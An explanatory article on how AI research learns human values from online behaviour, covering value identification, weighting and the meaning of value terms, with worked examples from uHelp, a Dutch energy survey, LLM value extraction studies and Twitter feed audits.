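# Learning human values from online interactions, and learning what value words mean

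## What there is to learn: which values, how much they matter, and what the words mean

Value learning is artificial intelligence research into what people value, so that machines can take it into account when they act. The evidence can come from questionnaires, but more and more of it comes from what people already do on computers, such as writing posts, choosing products, leaving ratings and talking to chatbots. This research has a practical use because software now recommends, allocates and decides on people's behalf, and people would like it to do so fairly and honestly. Those words are easy to agree on, but to act on them a machine has to learn which values matter to the people concerned, how much each one matters, and what the words mean in a particular place.

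### Values, preferences and value systems

Social psychologists have studied values for decades, and AI researchers mostly borrow their definitions. In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach called a value an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of affairs, is preferable to its opposite (quoted by Luigi Tomasi in *Values*, Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). Rokeach said that a value system organises such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance".

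*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations. Honesty is the same value at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns something specific. People use their values to judge actions and other people, and they rank those values by importance. The ranking matters because almost any act serves some values and works against others. For example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. These seven, along with power, achievement and universalism, make up Schwartz's list of ten basic values.

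A preference is broader than a value, because it is any ranking of one option above another. *Social Values and Norms*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of someone who prefers an equitable distribution of rewards to an inequitable one. That person holds a value, because the preference rests on a belief about what is desirable, whereas someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate just likes vanilla. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values and found that the field treats values, goals and preferences as interchangeable targets. Values and tastes are hard to tell apart in records of choices, because a click looks the same whichever one motivated it.

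Another thing to learn is what value terms mean. A value term is a label that names a value, such as "fairness" or "autonomy". Someone can know that people care about fairness without knowing what they would call fair. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, observes that AI research has usually specified values through such labels, without a formal account of what they mean.

### One app, two meanings of fairness

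uHelp, a mobile app from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, clearly illustrates the trouble this causes. People use it to find help within their social network, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that fairness emerged as an essential value in design meetings with prospective users.

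One group, an association of single parents in Barcelona, took fairness to mean a balance between giving and receiving help, so no member should keep asking for help without ever offering any. Later the team considered the app for a community that supports older people, where this rule conflicted with the community's values. Older members usually ask for help without volunteering, and the volunteers are there to give it. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

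Suppose an older member asks for help twelve times in one month and never offers any. Three volunteers respond, one of them ten times and the other two once each. The older member has behaved unfairly by the single parents' rule but has done nothing wrong by the other community's rule, under which the problem is that one volunteer handled ten of the twelve requests. If a program has learned only that its users value fairness, it has no basis for choosing between limiting the older member's requests and sending the next task to a different volunteer.

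The first of three questions is which values matter to these people in this context. Answering it is called value identification, and in the uHelp case this happened in the design meetings. The second question is how much each value matters, which is called its value weight. Working out the weights of a person or group is called value estimation, and the result can be a set of numbers or just a ranking. For example, three doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona told Osman and d'Inverno that justice came first at their hospital, followed by avoiding harm, patients' autonomy and beneficence, in that order.

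The operational meaning of a value term is a rule or function that determines how far a given action or outcome satisfies the term in a given context. Mathematically, this is a grounding function, which takes an action or outcome and returns one score for each value term. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also separates a value's label, the meaning that the grounding function gives it, and each person's value system, which builds on both.

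Which values people hold, how much each one matters to them, and what they mean by the words can vary independently. Both uHelp communities list fairness as a value, but even if both gave it the highest possible weight, they would still want opposite things from the software because they understand fairness differently. Two people may also agree completely about what is fair but disagree about whether fairness should come before speed.

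There is a dependence in one direction, though, because a weight has no definite content until someone has fixed the meanings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who can drive through the city centre or take a slightly slower motorway route. The efficiency score is the time cost, as a negative number, and the sustainability score does the same for fuel. The city route scores −1.8 and −2.0, the motorway −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are:

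- city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The motorway scores slightly higher overall, even though it is worse on the value that supposedly matters most. If we measure time in units half as long, both efficiency scores double. The totals become −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, so the city now scores higher. The traveller's weights haven't changed, so "efficiency matters twice as much" only makes sense relative to a particular way of scoring efficiency.

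### Asking people, or reading the records they leave

Osman and d'Inverno distinguish offline, online and mixed ways of obtaining values. In an offline approach people state their values themselves, in a survey, an interview or a workshop. The uHelp design meetings were of this kind. So is the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks respondents to rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives. (The European Social Survey had no room for that many questions, and Schwartz proposed a set of about twenty for it.)

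In an online approach, a machine learns from records of people's interactions. The machine doesn't have to update itself with every new piece of data, which is what "online" often means in machine learning. A program that reads a year of old product reviews in one go and estimates what the reviewers care about counts as online here. In a recent example, *AI and My Values* (2026), people talk casually about their day, a language model infers their values from the conversation, and the researchers compare its conclusions with a human baseline. Such records are much less tidy than a survey. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analyzed real conversations with the AI assistant Claude and identified 2,483 distinct human values, compared with Schwartz's ten.

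Osman and d'Inverno see a lot of promise in a mixed approach, in which the machine proposes and people correct it. Few users have the time or ability to specify formally everything they value, but they can approve or reject what a system has learned about them.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that asking people directly about their values often gets incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match how they behave. They conclude that researchers should observe behaviour and the reasons people give for it. Schwartz warns, however, that it is "hazardous" to infer someone's basic priorities from specific opinions, because several values can lie behind the same opinion. A respondent who names protecting free speech as the most important national goal is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but could also belong to an intolerant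 fringe group that fears the government. Circumstances also interfere with such inferences. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced a survey item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, the number of people who counted as "materialist" changed substantially.

A post or a click surely depends on the moment at least as much as a survey answer does, so this warning applies to online methods too. Schwartz's remedy is to ask about many opinions across many areas of life and look for consistencies, though he adds that there may not be any. Asking that much was too expensive for his survey, but online records can provide the same breadth cheaply, at least for people who leave a lot of them.

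Neither side of this argument addresses what value words mean. A single parent and a volunteer who works with older people could both give fairness the top score on a questionnaire and mention it constantly in their messages, yet mean different things by it.

### A framework with no step for meaning

Liscio and colleagues put the pieces together in a framework they call value inference. Its raw material is behavioural data, by which they mean both what people choose and how they justify it. From there it has three steps:

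1. Identification produces a list of the values relevant to the context.
2. Estimation works out how each person prioritises the values on the list.
3. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the whole group.

The last step involves its own ethical choice. A utilitarian method looks for the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian one tries to minimize the distance between the consensus and the person furthest from it. Liscio and colleagues also doubt that computation alone can do any of this well. People are often unaware of their own priorities, so the framework includes software agents that prompt them to reflect and to deliberate with others.

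None of the steps involves working out what a value term means. The paper acknowledges that how a person "interprets and prioritizes values depends on context", but it includes a step only for prioritising. In its example, policy makers consult the public about COVID-19 rules on a digital platform, and a software agent finds that the value system it has estimated for one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from the aggregated one. The agent considers whether the list of values was incomplete, whether it misread Amber's behaviour, or whether Amber disputes that there is a difference. It never considers that Amber and the other participants might mean different things by "safety" or "freedom".

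The framework could fail on uHelp without any visible sign. Identification would return "fairness" for both communities, estimation might well give it a high weight in both, and aggregation would produce a consensus that fairness matters a great deal. The results would not show that the communities disagree about what fairness means, and the disagreement would resurface as soon as the app had to assign a task.

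In the framework's defence, Liscio and colleagues favour values that people define within a specific context over generic ones. Following this approach, one could settle some of the meaning in the first step by listing "balanced give and take" and "even workload" as two values in place of one. This helps, but a narrower value can still be measured in more than one way. Osman and d'Inverno offer two measures of balanced give and take. One compares a member's requests with how often that member offered help, and the other compares them with how often others picked the member to help. They point out that under the second measure, people who volunteer and never get picked would lose the right to ask for anything. Even a concept as narrow as income inequality can be measured with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and, as Osman notes, many more.

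Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add the missing step with a method that learns the grounding function first and then individual value systems. The method assumes that everybody in the domain understands the values in roughly the same way, but they cite the two meanings of fairness from uHelp as a case where this might not hold.

### Two tools for learning from choices

Much of the work on learning from choices uses the Bradley–Terry rule, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a score, u, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

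P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the scores are equal, each option has a probability of one half. In the traveller example, the motorway scores −5.4 and the city −5.6, a difference of 0.2. Since exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, the rule gives the motorway a probability of 1/1.82, or about 55%. A difference of 1 would make it 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

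To learn the scores, a program starts with a record of which option people chose in each pair and adjusts the scores until the rule assigns high probability to those choices. A model that learns to score options this way is called a reward model. The formula is the same whatever question people were answering, but the meaning of the scores depends on the question. If people were asked which option they prefer, u measures overall preference, which mixes convictions with tastes. If they were asked "which of these is fairer?", which is a term-specific comparison, u is a score for fairness.

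The other tool, inverse reinforcement learning, deals with behaviour that unfolds over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the program looks for the way of acting that collects the most total reward. The inverse version assumes that a person acts optimally, or nearly so, for some unknown reward function, and searches for a function that would make the observed behaviour the best available. If a driver always takes the motorway, it might infer a penalty on fuel use. But a penalty on traffic lights would explain the same trips, and a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, since every action would then be equally good. Practical methods therefore need another criterion for choosing among the candidate functions.

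*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the primary paradigm of value learning for AI, and criticises it for reducing the hierarchical structure of human values to a single number, which can express that people value an outcome but not why. Liscio and colleagues add that it is infeasible to estimate people's values and their rationality at the same time. For example, a driver who takes a slow road may love the scenery or may have misread the map. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that the rewards such methods learn generally have no explicit link to named values. A reward function fitted to the older people's community on uHelp might predict very accurately who gets the next task, but no part of it would be labelled "fairness".

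## Finding named values in what people write and choose

Reward functions don't include names for values, so a designer who wants to know whether people care about fairness or privacy needs a method that outputs a list of value terms. Some of these methods only identify values, while others also estimate how much weight each person gives them. Early methods used word counts and human labels, and more recent ones use large language models.

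### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest approach is a value dictionary, which lists the words that go with each value. A program measures how often someone uses those words. If 4 of the 2,000 words in a person's posts are on the list for security, that person scores 0.2% for security. The Personal Values Dictionary, which Ponizovskiy and colleagues published in 2020, has word lists for Schwartz's values. Dictionaries take little computing power, and anyone can check a score by looking up the words behind it. But "I feel safe here" and "don't play it safe" would both count towards security, because the program ignores the words around "safe".

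A classifier can take the rest of the sentence into account. People label a sample of texts with the values the texts express, and the classifier learns to predict those labels for new texts. Teernstra and colleagues found that a classifier predicted the moral values in Twitter discussions more accurately than a hand-made dictionary, according to Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*.

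Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, applies this kind of analysis to whole online communities, such as those on Reddit. Social media posts cost much less to collect than survey answers and can include people surveys tend to miss, but they are also hasty, informal and often ambiguous. Borenstein warns that standardising the language before analysing it can erase what made a group distinctive, because unusual wording may be the group's own way of speaking.

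An energy survey in the Netherlands gives an idea of how accurate classifiers are. In spring 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked people to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices in writing. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one explanation, and four annotators marked the values they found in these texts. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) trained a Dutch language model to predict the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

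The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.64. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.64 means that the classifier misses 36% of the correct labels and that 36% of the labels it assigns are wrong. The researchers say similar studies did slightly better, probably because they had more data.

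### Axies: building a list for one context

A dictionary or classifier needs a list of values to start with. Schwartz's ten are the usual choice, but a municipality setting energy policy would learn little from how much its residents value hedonism. Axies, a method by Liscio and colleagues, builds a list for a specific context from what people have written about it. Annotators decide what the values are, and software helps them get through the text.

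Each annotator first works alone, reading opinions from a collection. The software represents every opinion as a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. To reduce repetition, it then picks the opinion farthest from everything the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already named. For example, an annotator who reads "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" might add the value "mental health" with "loneliness" as a keyword. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their list.

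The annotators then meet to combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they merge the pair, reword one or both, or leave both unchanged. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, a sentence explaining what holding it means in this context. For "economic prosperity" during the pandemic, the goal was "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

Liscio and colleagues had two groups of three annotators apply Axies to 59,461 opinions about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and to 3,221 from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey. An annotator needed a little over an hour per context to work through the opinions, and each group took nearly two more hours to agree on a list. The lists had between 9 and 14 values. The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and distrust, none of which is on Schwartz's list.

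Two graduate students with a policy background, who did not know which list each value came from, then rated how useful it would be for a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about that value. They rated the COVID values clearly higher than Schwartz's in the COVID context, and the energy values clearly higher than Schwartz's in the energy context. However, the COVID values did no better than Schwartz's in the energy context, so a list that is useful for one decision may be of little use for another.

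In a further test with 72 crowd workers, the Axies lists were easier to apply to opinions than Schwartz's, and the two groups' lists for the same context were broadly consistent but not identical. For energy, one group listed "distributional justice" and "equal opportunities" as separate values, where the other had just "fairness".

### Asking a language model to name the values

Using a language model removes the need for both the starting list and the annotators. *Values in the Wild* started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then extracted values from each conversation, with separate prompts for the user's values and the assistant's.

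The prompt for users' values directs the model to what users explicitly state about their beliefs, preferences or intentions. Requests for technical help or facts don't count as evidence of a value, even on a topic that involves values, and neither does someone else's text pasted in for editing. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then names each value in one to four words, or answers "none". If someone planning a family reunion says it should strengthen family bonds, the model should record "family bonds". It shouldn't infer "economic inclusivity" from the person's comparison of an expensive resort with a cheap campground.

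The researchers adopted this rule to protect privacy, but it leaves out many values. Under this rule, the model found values in 45.1% of the conversations. Another prompt in the same study, which classified how Claude responded to users' values, also let the model consider values that users "strongly" imply. With that prompt, the model found values in 64.3% of the conversations. How often people seem to express values therefore depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

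Six reviewers checked the prompts on 80 conversations and judged the lists of users' values to be right in 93.8% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Dutch classifier's 0.64, because the classifier had to reproduce labels that people had assigned beforehand. The reviewers saw the model's answer and decided whether it was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass. The study didn't measure how far the reviewers agreed with one another.

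Some of the extracted values reveal fairly little about the user. In a sample conversation, a user asks for shorter titles for fake fruit and plastic chillies in an online shop, and the model lists clarity, conciseness and efficiency as the user's values. These may well be values, but they could also just be what a shop needs from a product title. The study also gives no profiles of individuals, because its privacy protections remove any value that appears in only one or a few conversations. A builder can learn from it which values come up among Claude's users, but not which ones a particular user holds.

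### From chats to a personal profile

*AI and My Values* did produce individual profiles. Over about a month, 20 participants sent an average of 159 messages each to Day, a chatbot instructed to be a curious friend. The instructions never mentioned values. A language model then used the chats to answer a 57-question survey of Schwartz's values on each participant's behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the participant's own.

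On the six-point scale, the answers matched exactly in 30.1% of cases and were within one point of each other in 63.6%. Two sets of random answers would match about 17% of the time and be within one point about 44%, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough to replace the survey. It tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers.

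The five people who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One had misread several survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle and that she might express stronger opinions if she took the survey again. The survey is therefore an imperfect standard and may account for some of the mismatches.

Other mismatches arose because a subject never came up. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he didn't seem to think about it much. In fact, he had never mentioned it to Day. After reading the model's reasoning, he started to doubt his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true." The researchers treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but this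 case is a reason not to treat people's acceptance as proof of accuracy.

Another part of the study supports the same conclusion. The model answered questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them. On personal questions, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83. Answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged 3.70, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

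The model in *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) rates how strongly someone expresses each of Schwartz's ten values in a conversation, from 1 to 5, but can also output "no data". In early tests without this option, the model gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed.

Their system also produces a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. The 18 participants uploaded 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The system starts a new conversation wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. For each conversation, the model rates the values, how revealing the conversation is overall (its insight score), and how clearly each value shows in it (a confidence score), with both scores running from 0 to 100. The profile for a relationship is a weighted average of the ratings, in which each conversation counts as follows:

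weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

Suppose the model rates someone's achievement at 5 in a long conversation about exams, with an insight score of 100 and a confidence of 80. The weight is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. In a quick exchange about lunch, it rates achievement at 2, with an insight score of 0 and a confidence of 40, so the weight is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The weighted average is about 4.7, while a plain average would be 3.5.

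Koo and colleagues tested whether the profiles capture real differences between relationships. They held back some conversations and matched each one to the relationship with the most similar profile. The match was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. That is a modest result for a single conversation, but the method beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants.

Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a certain value in one relationship than in another. The system agreed with 71.2% of their non-neutral answers. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, so this figure doesn't measure how well it detects subtle ones. No outside annotators checked the ratings, because that would have meant showing them private chats.

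Participants could open the conversations behind each rating, and this changed some minds. One woman was surprised to score high on self-direction with her boss, until she read the messages and realised how much freedom he gave her. Others rejected some of their ratings. The system had counted one man's effort on a group project as concern for the group, when he "just wanted to get things done". It also treated jokes as literal statements. Some participants pointed out that they saved important conversations for phone calls or meetings. Several still found the overall differences between their relationships plausible.

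### From behaviour to motives

Chats contain only what people choose to type. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, instead record what people do on their computers. Their software takes screenshots for at least four days, and language models turn these into short factual observations. Another model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with each other, and infers a motive from each group. It does this first for each day and then across days, to find which motives persist.

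One observation can be evidence for several motives. Someone who juggles many administrative tasks may be taking on too much, which is more likely if they have also volunteered for extra work in the lab. But if several important tasks are unfinished, the juggling looks more like a way of putting them off. The system uses many pieces of evidence together, as Schwartz advised for opinions.

Nine participants gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some statements came from this system and others from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and habits. Participants found this system's inferred motives much more revealing (an average depth rating of 1.17, compared with −0.37). They rated the motives somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30, compared with 1.72), but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

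Participants objected most to conclusions about what was good for them. In a second study with 12 other people, the system told one man that the time he spent cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. A log of how he spent his time can't show whether he would want to spend it differently. Another participant said the system had captured who she was during spring break, the only period it had observed.

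The output also consists of sentences rather than a list of values, for instance that a student works hard for other people but avoids decisions about her own career. A builder who needs value terms would have to convert these sentences into terms, and could easily lose the detail that made them useful.

### When choices and explanations disagree

None of these methods uses people's explicit choices between options. The energy survey has both choices and written explanations, and Liscio and colleagues used it to work out how each participant ranks the five values.

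The rankings start from a table of which values are relevant to each policy. A value is relevant to a policy if annotators found it in at least 20 of all the participants' explanations for that policy. To rank one person's values from choices alone, the program scores each value by adding up the points that person gave to the policies it is relevant to. In one example from the paper, a participant gives 30 points to leaving energy to the market and divides the other 70 among four other policies. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it gets all 100 points. Cooperation gets 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

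Now suppose this person explains only the choice of the market and mentions only leadership. This conflicts with the ranking, which puts three other values above leadership. In such cases the method gives priority to the explanation. It rules out the higher-ranked values as this person's reasons for choosing the market, removes them from that policy in the person's own copy of the table, and adds up the points again.

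| Value | Choices alone | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership now ranks above cooperation, which has fallen from second place to fourth. The researchers combine this correction with two others. One compares a person's explanations for different policies. If someone justifies one policy only by leadership and another only by self-determination, leadership stops counting towards the second policy and self-determination stops counting towards the first. The other correction breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned.

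The case for trusting explanations comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, people's values should show up in the reasons they give. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, which would make stated reasons a poor guide to what drove a choice. The researchers acknowledge Haidt's view but set it aside because they want to support public participation in policy and are interested in how people deliberate. That seems fair for a consultation, but it would be less convincing for a system that has to predict what people will do.

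To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators often disagreed, so the main comparison uses only the cases where they gave the same answer. In those cases, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices alone.

Explanations alone did almost as well as the combined method, so most of the improvement came from reading what people wrote. The correction between policies, used by itself, did slightly worse than choices alone. Choices alone were an easy method to beat, because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies and so ranked first for every participant. The survey was already over, so nobody could ask the participants whether the rankings were right.

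The researchers also tested a way to choose whom to question first. A system would start with the participants whose choices and explanations disagree most, ask them to correct its reading of their explanations, and learn from the corrections. In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as the participants' answers, this worked no better than picking participants at random. The method tended to select people who had written few explanations. With so few explanations, most of a person's values are tied, so the resulting ranking looks very different from any ranking based on choices. These people also gave the classifier less text to learn from.

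### Which method to use

A fixed list of values is better for comparing people, relationships or periods, because they all get scores on the same scale. Unlike a list that a model makes up as it goes along, an established list also has a structure that researchers can check the results against. In Schwartz's theory, some values are neighbours, such as stimulation and hedonism, and others are opposites, such as stimulation and conformity. Koo and colleagues found that ratings of neighbouring values tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.26, while those of opposing values had a correlation of −0.17.

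An open list of values is better for finding ones that a standard list would miss, but it is hard to use for weighting them. The ten most common user values in *Values in the Wild* include "clarity", "clear communication", "directness", "simplicity" and "precision". Researchers have to decide how many different values these are before they can estimate how much a person cares about clarity.

For a particular decision, it therefore makes sense to start without a fixed list of values, settle on one after reading what people write, as Axies does, and only then estimate people's weights. A language model could probably now do much of the reading. People's time is better spent deciding which values to merge, because treating "distributional justice" and "equal opportunities" as one value or two affects every weight that follows.

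Explanations are worth collecting wherever people are willing to write them, but 500 of the 1,376 participants in the energy survey gave none. For those participants, choices are the only evidence, and choices help only if the options differ in the values they serve. Survey designers should make sure that no value is relevant to every option, because such a value will come first for everybody again.

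### Labels without a rule

Each of these methods produces a set of labels, possibly with weights. As with fairness on uHelp, the same label can stand for different things. In *Values in the Wild*, "authenticity" was the most common user value, and it came up most often when people were writing marketing copy, fiction and material to advance their careers. A participant in *Value Faces* compared her security scores in two working relationships. One score reflected her cautious wording when she asked for permission to run a study, and the other reflected her worries about data privacy.

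She could tell the difference by reading the messages, but software that acts on the label has to determine what would count as security in situations that haven't come up yet. Suppose that Súdwest-Fryslân adds a seventh policy, under which the municipality pays for home batteries and decides when they charge, and that one resident ranks self-determination first. The table of relevant values can't have a column for this policy until enough residents have written about it.

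The survey describes self-determination as the opportunity for residents to make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy. A free battery would let more people store their own power, but they would have no say in when it charges. The description doesn't settle whether storing power or controlling the charging matters more, even if we know that the resident cares about self-determination most.

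## Learning from clicks, ratings and follow-up messages without naming any value

Most software that adapts to people uses no value terms. A video site can recommend videos without estimating whether a viewer cares about tradition or security, as long as it can predict what the viewer will watch next. Such systems fit a score to behaviour. They can learn from the actions of millions of people, including many who would never fill in a survey or explain a choice in writing, but they depend on assumptions about why people click, reply or complain.

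### From a log entry to a changed system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a mortgage contract and gets a page of dense text. They write back "Shorter, please, and without the legal terms", and thank the chatbot for its second answer. A developer can turn this exchange into training data in four steps:

1. The log records an event, in this case the follow-up message, along with both answers.
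2. A program interprets the event as a preference. It stores a pair in which the second answer beats the first, although nobody asked the user to compare them.
3. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give the preferred answers higher scores, typically with the Bradley–Terry rule.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step in training ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

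Recommender systems can learn in much the same way. If a user clicks on one post out of five, the system records a preference for that post over the other four, and after it is updated, it ranks similar posts higher.

The program relies on assumptions about people when it interprets the event. If the user said thanks out of politeness, or clicked on a post to see how bad it was, the stored preference is wrong and every later step will repeat the mistake.

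### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

Social media platforms have the most experience with this kind of learning. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the task on Twitter, now X, where users write around 400 million posts a day and each user reads only a few hundred. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements. It earns money from attention, so it tries to keep people entertained, but that goal is too vague to determine which post to show next. Platforms therefore predict engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, likes and replies.

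In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The ten kinds included retweeting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an example to show what can go wrong. A party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host concludes that the guest would like more. But the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

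Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q and is otherwise done for the day. The impulsive side moves on to the next post with probability p, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. Until that point, each post is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected results of a visit are:

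posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the scrolling after that. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, more tempting content has these effects:

| Pull on the impulsive side (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
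|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of posts viewed would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It could also have reached 14 posts with content that held the reflective side's interest for longer. With p = 0 and q at about 0.93, the visit would be just as long, but the net benefit would be 7. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of a visit.

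This theoretical model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening online might disagree. The problem it describes arises even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat temptation as bad in itself. In one of their examples, more tempting posts are also more enjoyable, so making posts more tempting increases both engagement and benefit to users, up to a point.

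### Using one clear signal to interpret the others

A platform could try to estimate how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates whether people value a post. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated "the user values this" as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated its probability from everything the user did.

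The researchers needed an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they were confident about. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification. A like would have been a poor anchor because people also use likes to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They then drew a diagram of which actions depend on which others, set the starting probability at 50%, and fitted the model to three days of data.

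In the model, a click raised the probability that the user valued the notification to 65%, watching a video to 77%, replying to 93%, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence if the user had opened it from the notification on their phone's home screen (91%), but weak evidence if they were already in the app (64%).

In an earlier version, most actions, including opening a notification, seemed to lower the chance that people valued the notification. This happened because people often open a notification before deciding that they want to see fewer like it, and the diagram had left out this connection. The researchers noticed the error because the results looked implausible to them, and they judged the corrected version the same way. They recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers but didn't do so here. The percentages therefore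 depend heavily on the choice of anchor and on the designers' sense of what is reasonable.

### Comparing feeds with what users say

The later Twitter audit did ask users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States. Each person's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants had not seen the feed beforehand. They rated the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

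Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want, at least for political posts.

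The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey, which is unlike scrolling. But the comparison used the accounts each person followed, so a preference for following angry people can't explain the difference.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds directly with people's values. They studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, and used a language model to label the values in posts according to a 19-value version of Schwartz's list. They then correlated each person's stated ranking of values with two other rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

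Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15. In a replication, this second correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

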